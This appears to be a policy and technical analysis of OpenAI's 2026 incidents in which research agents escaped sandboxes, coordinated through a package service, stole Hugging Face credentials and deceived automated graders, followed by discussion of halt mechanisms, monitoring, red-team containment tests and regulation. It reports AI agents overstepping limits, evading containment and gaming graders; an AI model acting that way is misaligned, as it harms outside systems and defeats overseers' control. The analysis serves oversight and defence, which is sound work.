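Coverage is wide but may not be complete yet. OpenAI says Control Room connects every research inference workload. 凤凰网 reports that the fail-closed mechanism covers all frontier research workloads and that OpenAI is still extending it to other research. Customer products run on a more centralised system with its own means of shutting models down.

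A central record of jobs also helps with the problem OpenAI had in July, when staff overlooked a running model from the research model's family. If a job must appear in the record to get any output, staff don't have to remember that it exists.

Stopping the model does not undo what it has already done. A program that an agent has started may keep running, and stolen credentials remain valid until someone revokes them. Later agents can also use material that earlier ones left behind, as they did on July 19. Responders would have to clean all this up after Control Room had stopped the model.

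### Which step takes the most time

The table compares the three responses with OpenAI's targets. The last row assumes that staff use the full 30 minutes and then order a halt through Control Room.

| Case | Detection | Judgement | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 27 | Alert the day after agents gained administrator rights | Staff investigated and let the run continue | None; OpenAI took the package service offline on July 5 |
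| UK AI Security Institute, July 28 | Possibly up to three days | About an hour, including the halt | Included in the hour |
| OpenAI, September 20 | Within 15 minutes | Acknowledged after 3 minutes | About 2 hours 30 minutes |
| OpenAI's targets with Control Room | 30 minutes from when the monitors surface the activity | 30 minutes | 35 seconds at most |

The slowest step was different each time. In June it was judgement, and a faster switch would not have helped because nobody intended to use it. At the institute it was probably detection. On September 20 it was the halt, which took about nine-tenths of the roughly 2 hours and 48 minutes. If Control Room had existed and the responder had used it when acknowledging the alert, the run would have ended in under 19 minutes.

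If Control Room works as described, the halt takes 35 seconds, less than 1% of the hour that the targets allow. Nearly all the remaining time goes to detection and judgement, so OpenAI would gain little in practice from an instant halt while people still have half an hour for judgement.

Whether an hour is fast enough depends on what the agents are doing. OpenAI's event log gives times for several steps taken by its agents:

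- On May 26, agents set up a relay on Hugging Face's servers and were using it to reach other sites five minutes later.
- On June 26, agents gained administrator rights over the package service and created two administrator accounts within 22 minutes.
- On July 11, an agent uploaded a dataset designed to attack Hugging Face. Stolen production credentials were on the message board 29 minutes later.

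An agent could complete any of these within the 30-minute target for an alert. Larger attacks take longer. The agents needed almost 13 hours to get from running commands on one Hugging Face server to administrative access across several clusters. A one-hour response would therefore have stopped most of that attack, but not the initial theft of credentials.

People can't shorten the 30 minutes of judgement much without becoming careless. For the most dangerous kinds of behaviour, the obvious remedy is for software to pause the run at once and for people to decide whether to resume it, as already happened with OpenAI's monitor for long sessions in July.

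### OpenAI's claim about the July attack

OpenAI claims that its new behaviour monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. Readers can check at least the timing of this claim against the event log. An agent first obtained internal information from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC on July 11, so the page would have had to come before 04:38 UTC on July 10.

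| Event | Time before the breach |
|---|---|
| Agents reach the public internet from the rebuilt package service | 3 days, 4 hours |
| First post on the new message board | 2 days, 12 hours |
| Agents run commands inside another company's customer workload | 1 day, 20 hours |
| Agents find a leaked credential for another outside service | 1 day, 10 hours |
| An agent shares 14 Hugging Face credentials with the others | 19 hours |

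The monitors would have had at least four opportunities before the deadline, in addition to the two occasions on July 9 when agents took control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. They could have missed several of these and the claim would still have been true. Acting on the discovery of the 14 credentials would have been too late to make the claim true, but could still have prevented the breach.

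So the timing is plausible. The evidence that the monitors would have raised the alarm is weaker, because of hindsight. OpenAI acknowledges the benefit of hindsight only for its reviews of past runs, but the deployed monitors may well have gained from the same lessons, and a detector tuned on an incident ought to recognise that incident.

The claim also doesn't include a false-alarm rate. A monitor that paged staff about every ExploitGym run would also have caught the attack, but staff would have learned to ignore its alerts long before July 8.

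Alerting staff does not by itself stop a run. Staff had already seen warning signs around May 26, more than six weeks before the breach, and on June 27, two weeks before it. Another warning on July 8 would have helped only if the people who received it had acted differently. On this point, the rule that staff must pause unless they can show the alarm is false is probably a bigger improvement than the classifiers.

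The September 20 escape is better evidence about detection because it happened after OpenAI had deployed the new monitoring, and by a different route. The alert came within 15 minutes, but one success doesn't show how many escapes the monitors missed. OpenAI's October account describes ways to find out, including tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming. Audits are especially useful because they can find cases that never set off an alert. To estimate how many cases the monitors miss, reviewers have to read a random sample of the runs that the monitors passed as harmless. That sample has to be very large if the behaviour occurs only once in 100,000 runs.

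## Testing whether the containment holds

Red-teaming can test the barriers around a model as well as the monitors. A company orders some agents to look for a way out and records how far they get. OpenAI published the results of a very large exercise of this kind on October 23, 2026. Its agents found ways through each main type of barrier the company had been strengthening since July.

### What a test adds to a design document

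A system may not behave as its design document describes. In Irregular's tests, OpenAI's models had instructions saying they had no internet access, but the machines were online. OpenAI's own July workloads had no direct internet access, as designed, but agents still got out through the package service. A reviewer who read only the documents would probably have approved both setups.

Testers still need the document, because it defines what counts as a failure. OpenAI's technical report uses the word "invariant" for a security property that must always hold. One invariant might be that no training workload can reach the public internet, directly or through another service. Testers try to break it, and a single success shows that it doesn't hold. In June, staff saw agents using the package service as a message board and let the run continue. They would have found that harder to justify if a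 written invariant had forbidden communication between separate runs.

The safety documentation that OpenAI proposed in September would be most useful for a restart if it listed the attacks testers tried against each invariant, the model they used, and the exact configuration they attacked. The configuration matters because it may be different a week later.

### Testing again when the system changes

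During the two-week pause in August, OpenAI hardened its research environments and red-teamed them. An agent escaped through a wrong setting on September 20, 33 days after the company reported this work. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) described the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack as insufficient. It is unclear whether the red team missed the wrong setting in August or somebody changed it later, in which case no test in August could have caught it.

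OpenAI's technical report lists several ways security gaps can open by accident. People make mistakes, or they change a system without realising that the change matters for security. Seemingly unrelated changes can also combine over days or weeks to open a gap. This is probably the hardest case for reviewers, because each change looks fine by itself.

If there is a 1% chance each day that some change opens a gap in the containment, the chance of at least one gap within 30 days is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%. A monthly test that catches every gap would leave a gap open for 15 days on average, and a daily test would leave it open for half a day.

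A program that tries to open a forbidden connection can run every few minutes because it uses almost no resources. A search for unknown flaws may occupy many agents for days, so it makes more sense to repeat it after a major change, such as a new shared service or a more capable model.

OpenAI wrote in August that it was investing in automated, continuous attacks on its own boundaries. Its technical report described a more gradual plan, in which existing security teams made the initial assessments while the company worked towards autonomous testing. Any testing in place by September 20 either did not cover the filter that failed or did not detect the fault. By November 18, OpenAI reported that its strongest models were continually testing the containment.

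The company is also automating repairs. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes a "Defense Factory" that continuously finds, validates and fixes vulnerabilities. Finding flaws faster doesn't help much if patching them takes weeks.

### The October 23 results

OpenAI had teams of its most capable agents attack copies of its infrastructure, which were isolated so that a successful attack would not become another incident. The agents used hundreds of billions of tokens, according to DIGIT's *OpenAI Report Reveals How AI Models Escape Security Controls* (2026). One agent writing 50 tokens a second would take about 190 years to produce 300 billion tokens, although the agents may have read some of the total rather than written it.

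OpenAI explicitly told the agents to look for weaknesses and supplied some of them with source code and technical documentation. Some tests also assumed that the sandbox had already been lost. The findings fall into three classes:

- Escapes from virtual machines. Agents combined software flaws to break out of lightweight virtual machines and run code on the hosts beneath them.
- Limited paths to the internet. Agents found vulnerabilities in almost every remaining service that gave the training infrastructure some outside connection.
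- Communication between isolated tasks. Agents passed information between environments that should have been separate, though mostly slowly and with difficulty.

The agents also found weaknesses in services that handle authentication, logging and monitoring. These deserve particular attention because other defences depend on them.

OpenAI patched software, tightened network restrictions and added monitoring. It also found flaws in three open-source projects and worked with their maintainers to fix them: gVisor; Kata Containers, which runs containers inside lightweight virtual machines; and Moby, the project behind Docker. Other companies use the same tools, so the repairs should help them too.

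The results show that flaws remained after two rounds of hardening, in July and August. Testers found a vulnerability in nearly every service they examined, so it is reasonable to expect more that they have not found. This is a reason to remove any service that research can manage without, since patching the package service in July did not contain agents for long. The results do not show how often agents would escape during ordinary training, because an agent with the source code and orders to break out has a much better chance than one working on a spreadsheet.

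### Starting from inside

An ordinary red-team test starts where the agent normally works. In an assumed-breach test, the testers start with the access an attacker would have after defeating one of the barriers, such as administrator rights on the sandbox's host, and try to get further.

Starting agents on the host, outside the sandbox, measures how well the remaining barriers work. An ordinary test provides little evidence about those barriers if the sandbox is good, because few agents reach them. If 1% of agents get out of the sandbox, only about 10 of 1,000 will reach the network controls. Even if all 10 fail there, the controls might let through as many as a quarter of the agents that reach them, at the usual 95% confidence level. If all 1,000 start on the host and fail, that upper limit drops to about 0.3%.

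Assumed-breach tests also help with flaws that nobody has discovered. Without knowing about the flaw in the package service, OpenAI could have given agents control of the service and watched them reach the internet from there. These tests show which credentials an intruder can reach from a given position and how long monitoring takes to detect the intrusion.

A test that starts on the sandbox's host shows little about what an agent could do after taking over a shared service or stealing an administrator's password, so testers need to try all three starting points. These tests also don't measure how likely the first breach is. To estimate the overall risk, a company has to combine a measurement of that likelihood with the test results, without treating the two as independent.

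### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers run n independent trials, each with the same unknown chance p of a breach. The chance that every trial is clean is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest value of p that fits reasonably well with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the upper bound on the breach rate is about 1%, with 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher than that, 300 trials in a row would all be clean less than 5% of the time. The true rate could be far lower, or zero.

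A 1% bound is less reassuring when a company carries out many runs. The table uses 1,200 future runs because about 1,200 agents used the message board in July.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the breach rate | Chance of at least one breach in 1,200 runs, if the rate is at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | Practically certain |
| 1,200 | 0.25% | 95% |
| 12,000 | 0.025% | 26% |
| 120,000 | 0.0025% | 3% |
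| 358,000 | 0.0008% | 1% |

A clean test is therefore weak evidence that an equally long period of work will pass without a breach. To limit the overall chance of a breach to 1%, testers need about 300 clean trials for each planned run. That many full red-team attempts would be expensive, but that many short automated ones may be feasible.

These figures assume that the trials are independent, but in real tests they aren't, because copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. If 1,200 attempts amount to 12 approaches, each repeated 100 times, the testers have tested only 12 approaches, and the upper bound on the share of approaches that would work is about 22%.

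The bound also applies only to the model that the testers used. If an escape takes three steps and a model succeeds at each step 5% of the time, it escapes in 0.0125% of attempts, and there is an 86% chance of seeing no escapes in 1,200 trials. A model ten times as good at each step, succeeding half the time, would escape a thousand times as often, in 12.5% of attempts, or about 150 times in 1,200 trials.

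A model's willingness to work around a sandbox can change as abruptly as its skill at doing so. OpenAI's previous models would stop and return to the user when they reached the limits of a sandbox, but the more persistent model that the company described in July did not. Even millions of clean runs with the older models would not have shown how the newer one would behave.

The formula also fails if the model adapts, because p then changes from one trial to the next. When agents leave notes for one another, later attempts become more likely to succeed. RL can have the same effect without notes if it rewards agents for probing their surroundings.

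In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra of METR calls it a "losing battle" to focus solely on securing test environments, because "your agents are going to be much more capable in six months". Cotra argues that developers also have to remove the agents' motivation to cheat. On security, OpenAI expects the defence to improve along with the models, which it thinks will soon do most security work, including defending against other models.

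OpenAI's answer works better for evaluations than for training. Before an evaluation, the company can have the model it plans to test attack the containment. But a training run may end with a model more capable than any tester available at the start. The obvious remedy is to repeat the attack during the run, using the newest checkpoint against an isolated copy of the environment, and to stop the run if the checkpoint gets out. Any capabilities gained since the last checkpoint would still be untested, but that gap is much smaller than the one between two generations of models.

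### AI models as testers

Human red teams could not have tested as much in a few weeks as OpenAI's agents did. Models can read large amounts of code, try many combinations of small weaknesses, and repeat the work whenever something changes. The work still involves people. In an earlier security sprint, OpenAI mobilised more than 250 people and used its latest cyber models to find and fix vulnerabilities across the company.

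A company's own models are useful for testing containment because the model being contained is a very relevant attacker, and it probably won't use a flaw it can't find. Shared blind spots become a problem when the model's successor arrives. They are also a problem when models of the same family wrote or reviewed the defences, because the tester may miss the same mistakes as the author.

The tester's honesty is harder to ensure. OpenAI's July agents tried to deceive the automated graders judging them, so a company cannot assume that a similar model will report everything it finds. It might stop early and describe its search as thorough or, worse, leave out a flaw that could be useful later. OpenAI found little evidence that the agents also tried to thwart human reviewers, which is somewhat reassuring, but that finding is about past behaviour in a different kind of task.

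Cotra and the other outside investigators of the July incident had the same difficulty. They had six days to go through the message board and 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning, so they relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the hack. Cotra told Axios that the team did not believe this agent had deceived them but had no way to confirm that.

For red-teaming, the problem is mostly with negative results. Staff can reproduce an attack that a model reports without having to trust the model, but if it reports no flaws, they have only that report and the record of what it tried. One way to check is to plant known flaws in the test environment without telling the model. A model that finds all 20 planted flaws probably misses fewer than 14% of flaws of that kind, by the same calculation as before. The planted flaws have to look natural, because a model that recognises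 them could report those and hide others.

A company can also have models from different families and outside people test the containment. KSL reported that METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in October, which suggests that even a search as large as OpenAI's benefits from outside testing.

### The Cathedral partnership

On November 2, OpenAI announced that it was preparing another internal security sprint with Cathedral, an outside security firm. The firm's researchers and OpenAI's teams will together use OpenAI's models to attack OpenAI's defences. OpenAI expects Cathedral's researchers to bring different expertise and ways of looking for weaknesses.

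The arrangement should help with the blind spots of OpenAI's staff, who know how their systems are supposed to work and may not think to question it. It will probably help less with the models' blind spots, since Cathedral will be using the same models. Adding another developer's model would help more with these, but OpenAI would have to be willing to give that model access to its source code.

OpenAI described the sprint's target broadly, as its systems and platforms. How useful the sprint is as evidence for a restart will depend on how much of it covers the research clusters and whether the testers can start from inside them. Gavin Kliger, Cathedral's chief executive, praised OpenAI for "setting an important example", but Cathedral is a partner in the work. No results appear to have been published by early December.

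## Who sets the requirements

In 2026 OpenAI set its own standard for how well containment had to work before halted workloads could run again. It also chose the tests, judged the results and approved the restarts. When the company delayed Astra in August, a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily. Standards bodies and legislatures also set requirements for AI developers, but most concern theft, released products or what a company must publish.

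### The High and Critical thresholds

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025, tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model's cyber capability is High if it removes an existing bottleneck to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

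These thresholds measure what a model can do, so they indicate little about how well OpenAI contains it. They also concern very large harms, defined in the framework as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The July incident did far less harm than that. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) confirms that GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only High. The research model that led the attack was about the same size, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The rules for Critical models would probably not have applied to either model.

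OpenAI's rules for High models covered some of what went wrong. They require security controls during development, including workload isolation, network segmentation, least privilege, prompt patching and approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure. In July, agents escaped from a container through a flaw that was already public, and many workloads shared one credential that agents could turn into administrator rights. That credential is hard to reconcile with least privilege, even if OpenAI wrote these controls mainly to keep people from stealing or tampering with models.

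The framework requires less of OpenAI when the danger comes from the model itself. OpenAI needs safeguards against misalignment, meaning behaviour a model's developers did not intend, only when it deploys a High cyber model internally on a large scale. An evaluation on a research cluster may not count as deployment. The framework covers models that OpenAI plans to release and significant agents that it uses only internally, so it is debatable whether it covered a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, settles such cases.

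An appendix lists suitable safeguards, but only as examples, so a team could follow the framework without using any particular one. It suggests restricting a model's internet access, credentials and files, and its ability to store things from one run to the next. The limit on storage would have addressed the message board. The appendix also suggests "canary evaluations", in which a model tries to get past deliberately weakened versions of the company's controls. If the model fails, that is some evidence that the real controls will hold.

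### Who recommends, decides and oversees

Before OpenAI releases a covered model, staff write two reports. The Capabilities Report gives the test results. The Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could occur, how well each safeguard works, and how much risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group reads both and can recommend going ahead, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient.

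The recommendation then goes to OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee. Leadership makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. It also appoints the group's members and chair to renewable one-year terms. It can decide without the group, and the framework states that the group has no power to "filibuster".

That arrangement makes sense for an emergency halt, which no committee should be able to delay by failing to meet, but much less sense for a restart. OpenAI could easily let leadership stop any run on its own but require the group's written view before a run resumes. The September guidelines, which let each of several senior leaders veto a run, would partly achieve this.

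The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership and can demand reports and review decisions. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course, and it is the only body in the framework that can overrule the chief executive. But the framework does not require the committee to approve a run in advance, so its oversight may come after the run has started.

The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit parent. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure in 2025, they obtained 20 concessions. The most important, according to Not For Private Gain, requires directors of the new corporation to consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide on safety and security. Under this rule, a competitor's upcoming model release would not be a valid reason for a director to approve a restart. The rule would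 be hard to enforce, though, because OpenAI's mission is to ensure that advanced AI benefits everyone, and a director could sincerely believe that this requires OpenAI to stay ahead.

The group also depends on the people who run the tests and write the reports. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, the month of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says the team remains. Either way, the framework does not require a separate team to write the report it guarantees the group.

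### The August 7 finding about Astra

OpenAI concluded on the night of August 6 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and announced this the next day. It paused the Astra work that did not meet its stricter security requirements and planned tests with government agencies and AI safety organisations.

The framework appears to require more than that. For Critical cyber capability, it requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 no such standard existed, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It had not published an update when Astra arrived. On a strict reading, all development of Astra should have stopped on August 7. But on August 18 OpenAI reported that some Astra training and evaluations already met its new requirements,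 and that only the rest remained paused.

OpenAI can answer that Astra was not yet confirmed as Critical and that OpenAI was writing the missing standard as it went. The first point is fairly weak, because the framework also requires extra safeguards for models that OpenAI forecasts will become Critical. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, also describes treating a model as having crossed a threshold when OpenAI could not rule it out. The second point is better. The halt rule is meant to ensure adequate safeguards during development, and OpenAI did stop the work that lacked them, so it followed the rule's purpose more clearly than its wording.

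On September 1 OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer flaws. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system.

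In the same announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. It had tested the model and strengthened the safeguards in the 25 days since August 7. Its largest RL run, for future versions of Astra, had restarted four days before the announcement.

### The promised revision of the framework

On August 18 OpenAI promised to revise its Preparedness Framework to bring together monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment, but it did not explain how. On September 28 it was still working on a framework to codify its training guidelines. By early December OpenAI appears not to have published a revised Preparedness Framework.

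The closest thing to a revision is the document that OpenAI published on November 18. 日本時事新聞 describes its three stages:

| Stage | How OpenAI uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training, testing and use in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work, outside isolation | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers and the public use it | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

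During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. At the internal stage, the model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Before the model gets this access, it has to pass tests of its alignment and of how easily people can monitor it.

This fills part of the gap exposed in July, because the protections now depend on where a model runs as well as how capable it is. A High model in a research test must be isolated whether or not anyone plans to release it. The document also mentions stopping training if the evidence of safety falls short of the standard. But the Safety Advisory Group "may" examine the decisions at each stage, so it doesn't have to. 日本時事新聞 also reports no numerical pass mark for the safety reviews between stages.

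### What other developers publish

OpenAI now publishes more about containing models in research than its competitors do, probably because it has had more to explain.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has long tied stronger protections to a model's capabilities. In May 2025 the company activated the policy's third level of protection for one of its models. The measures included a cap on how quickly data could leave the systems that held the model's weights. The cap is a good defence against theft because a large model's weights take up so much space. It hardly affects an agent attacking another company, because the agent's commands may be only a few thousand characters long.

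The network limits and checks that Anthropic introduced in 2026 do address such an agent, but Anthropic announced them in posts about particular incidents and can drop them without amending its policy.

The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025) recommends levels of security against weight theft for models that cross certain thresholds. It calls for a safety review before release, and also before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. For models that might undermine human control, it proposes automated monitoring of their reasoning as a first defence. It sets no standard for the sandbox or network in which a model trains.

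Meta's Frontier AI Framework (2025) requires the company to stop developing any model that reaches the framework's critical level and to limit access to a small number of experts. The company must also protect the model against hacking and theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable, which leaves a lot of room for judgement. xAI's Risk Management Framework (2025) focuses on misuse by customers and on the model's honesty, and does not cover containing training runs. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found in late 2025 that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had published no frontier safety framework.

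None of the frameworks from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI states how quickly the company must be able to stop a run, or who may restart one after an escape. The four companies may have good internal rules on both, but researchers can't compare their restart conditions with OpenAI's, which are the only ones published.

### Technical standards

The best-known outside standard for AI security is *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024), from the research organisation RAND. It defines five security levels by the attacker each should withstand. Level 1 should stop amateurs. Level 3 should stop attackers with about ten skilled people, several months and $1 million, including criminal gangs and insiders. Level 5 should stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states, with about a thousand people and up to $1 billion.

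The scale is hard to apply to a model acting on outside systems. It measures an attacker by people, money and time, whereas about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face at very little cost per agent. The very strict network isolation at the highest levels would hinder agents too, but few companies could reach those levels soon.

A much older standard, SP 800-53, better addresses the danger to outside systems. It is a general catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the Preparedness Framework cites it among the standards that OpenAI's practices align with. One control blocks all network traffic except what an organisation has specifically allowed, and another detects and blocks outgoing traffic that threatens other people's systems. NIST wrote the second control with infected office computers in mind, but it closely matches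 what OpenAI needed in July.

NIST has also written guidance on developing generative AI securely, mostly about protecting code, data and models from tampering. In August 2025 it began work on control overlays for AI, which are sets of controls selected from its catalogue for particular uses, including single-agent and multi-agent systems. The overlays should be more useful for containment, but they are voluntary for private companies.

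The UK AI Security Institute's guidance is more specific. Its Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit (2025) helps evaluators choose an environment based on which tools the model has, how well the sandbox separates it from the host, and what it can reach over the network. Evaluators can use the toolkit to judge how much isolation an environment provides, but someone still has to decide how much a test needs, as the institute's own trouble with live internet access in July 2026 shows.

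The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023, has published briefs on security practices and on safeguards for dangerous capabilities. The briefs describe what member companies consider good practice but do not set a minimum standard.

| Standard or guidance | Against theft of a model | Against a model acting outwards |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's security levels | Its main purpose | Indirectly, through network isolation at the highest levels |
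| NIST's SP 800-53 | Broad coverage | Controls on outgoing traffic apply, though NIST did not write them for AI agents |
| NIST's guidance on generative AI development | Covers tampering and theft | Little |
| UK AI Security Institute's toolkit | Little | Its main purpose, for evaluations |
| Frontier Model Forum's briefs | General good practice | Some safeguards, no containment standard |

A company could build a decent restart checklist from the NIST and UK documents. But the documents lack a threshold suited to this purpose, such as the attack that a training environment must withstand before a model of a given capability may run in it.

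### What US state laws require

A law can require a company to publish its safety rules and follow them, or it can specify what the rules must achieve. Most of the new AI laws are of the first kind, which a company can easily comply with by promising little.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has applied since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights and manages risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of the risks from internal use.

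SB 53 thus covers activity inside the company, but it does not specify how strong a sandbox must be or when a halted run may resume. It counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not occur in an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour. It is arguable whether the July incident met those conditions, because ExploitGym was an evaluation but was not designed to test whether agents would deceive their graders.

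OpenAI sets out its legal commitments and its voluntary ones in separate documents. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is its official framework under SB 53, and the risk assessments it describes apply to models that OpenAI has released and only "in some cases" to internal ones. Its highest tier of cyber capability has almost the same definition as the Critical threshold in the voluntary Preparedness Framework, but the legal document omits the Preparedness Framework's rule to halt development at that level. It only rules out deploying a model whose remaining risk is too high, and allows continued development if the risk is acceptable. OpenAI might therefore not be breaking the law if it broke its halt rule.

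New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and largely follows California's approach, with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have required developers to meet a standard, although a vague one, but the governor and legislature later agreed on amendments that removed the ban.

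Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026), it is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028. An audit makes it harder for a company to ignore its own framework, but it strengthens a weak framework only if auditors must also judge whether the framework is good enough.

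### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act comes closer to setting a standard. Under Article 55, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that stem from a model's development. They must also keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure and report serious incidents. Developers can sign the Code of Practice to show that they comply. Signatories agree to continue developing a model only if they have found its systemic risks acceptable, and to protect against insider threats, including models that try to copy themselves out of the developer's systems. The code lists sandboxes as a safeguard.

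OpenAI's legal framework reflects this. Under insider threats, it says the company's models run in sandboxes "with restricted egress by default", meaning that their outbound access is limited. OpenAI was already restricting direct egress in July, so it could have met the literal terms of this promise throughout the escape.

The code also leaves each company to define what level of risk is acceptable. The European Commission can require a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, and can restrict a model's sale or withdraw the model from the market. The Commission has no express power to approve the restart of a training run.

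### The dispute over the EU's research exemption

Article 2 of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development on AI models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. Some lawyers think the law therefore doesn't cover internal testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

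The Act's text strongly supports their reading. RL training and cyber evaluations are development and testing in the ordinary sense. The Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, and OpenAI never planned to do that with its research model. Legislators also had a sensible reason for the exemption, since they did not want every laboratory experiment to need legal clearance.

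The Act can also be read as applying before release. Article 55 explicitly covers risks from development, which would make little sense if the Act excluded everything that happens before a model is released. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines count a model's life cycle from the start of its main pretraining run. The exemption also has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face's servers were live systems.

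That exception probably doesn't cover OpenAI's accident. The Act defines real-world testing as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, in order to gather data, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to leave the simulation.

A better argument for applying the law is that GPT-5.6 Sol was a commercial product. The exemption covers only work before a model's release, so it probably doesn't protect tests on a model that customers were already using. The companies' side has the stronger case on the research model, which produced most of the July activity, so the law may apply most clearly to the smaller part of the incident. If legislators want to cover dangerous models that never reach the market, they should probably amend the exemption, since a court may not be willing to interpret the law that broadly.

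### The Davis-Besse reactor

When a US nuclear plant shuts down because of serious performance problems, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can place it under a special oversight process and refuse to let it restart. No authority has this power over AI training.

In March 2002, while the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio was shut down for refuelling, workers found a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the reactor's high-pressure cooling water. Within about a week, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sent the plant's operator, FirstEnergy, a letter confirming that the plant would not restart without the agency's approval.

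The NRC set up an oversight panel, which published a restart checklist. FirstEnergy had to replace the damaged lid, explain why its staff had missed years of warning signs, and show that its inspection programmes and management had improved. The panel held public meetings, and NRC inspectors checked the work. The wider review found other faults, including a risk that debris could block the emergency cooling system. FirstEnergy would probably have missed some of these if it had only replaced the lid. The NRC allowed the restart in March 2004 and ordered annual independent assessments for the next five years.

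| Question | Davis-Besse | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who could refuse a restart? | The NRC | OpenAI's leadership or board |
| Who wrote the conditions? | An NRC panel | OpenAI |
| How long did the shutdown last? | Two years | Two days for the cyber evaluations in early July; 11 days for the halt in September |
| What did the conditions cover? | The damage, related equipment, management and safety culture | In early July, mainly the flaw that agents had used; later, isolation, networks, monitoring and review |

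OpenAI's July 7 restart was roughly like FirstEnergy replacing the reactor lid at Davis-Besse and restarting the reactor without review by an outside panel. Such a panel, working from a checklist, would have asked about the shared credential, the message board, and why staff had let the run continue in June.

Outside control did not guarantee caution, however. In late 2001 NRC staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse for inspection by the end of the year, but the agency then accepted FirstEnergy's request to keep it running until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that a wish to limit the company's costs had strongly influenced this decision. FirstEnergy had also given the agency inaccurate information about the state of the lid, and the NRC later fined the company for doing so.

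The comparison also has a technical limit. Engineers know the design of a reactor's lid, so they can measure the steel and calculate the pressure it will bear, but nobody can yet calculate how likely a new model is to escape from a given sandbox. An AI regulator could quite easily copy the NRC's power to refuse a restart, but it would have to base many more of its decisions on judgement.

### Company rules and outside rules

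Anthropic argued for company-set rules in a 2025 transparency proposal, saying that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because AI evaluation methods become outdated within months. Holden Karnofsky argued in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) that companies can adopt and revise voluntary commitments faster than governments can write laws, and that experience with these commitments can later inform regulation.

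OpenAI's response to the July incident supports both arguments to some extent. It cut off outbound access for its container workloads on July 20 and published new requirements within a month, which a legislature could not have done. OpenAI's engineers also knew which services connected its clusters to the internet. An outside rule that only banned direct internet access would have had no effect, because OpenAI already blocked it.

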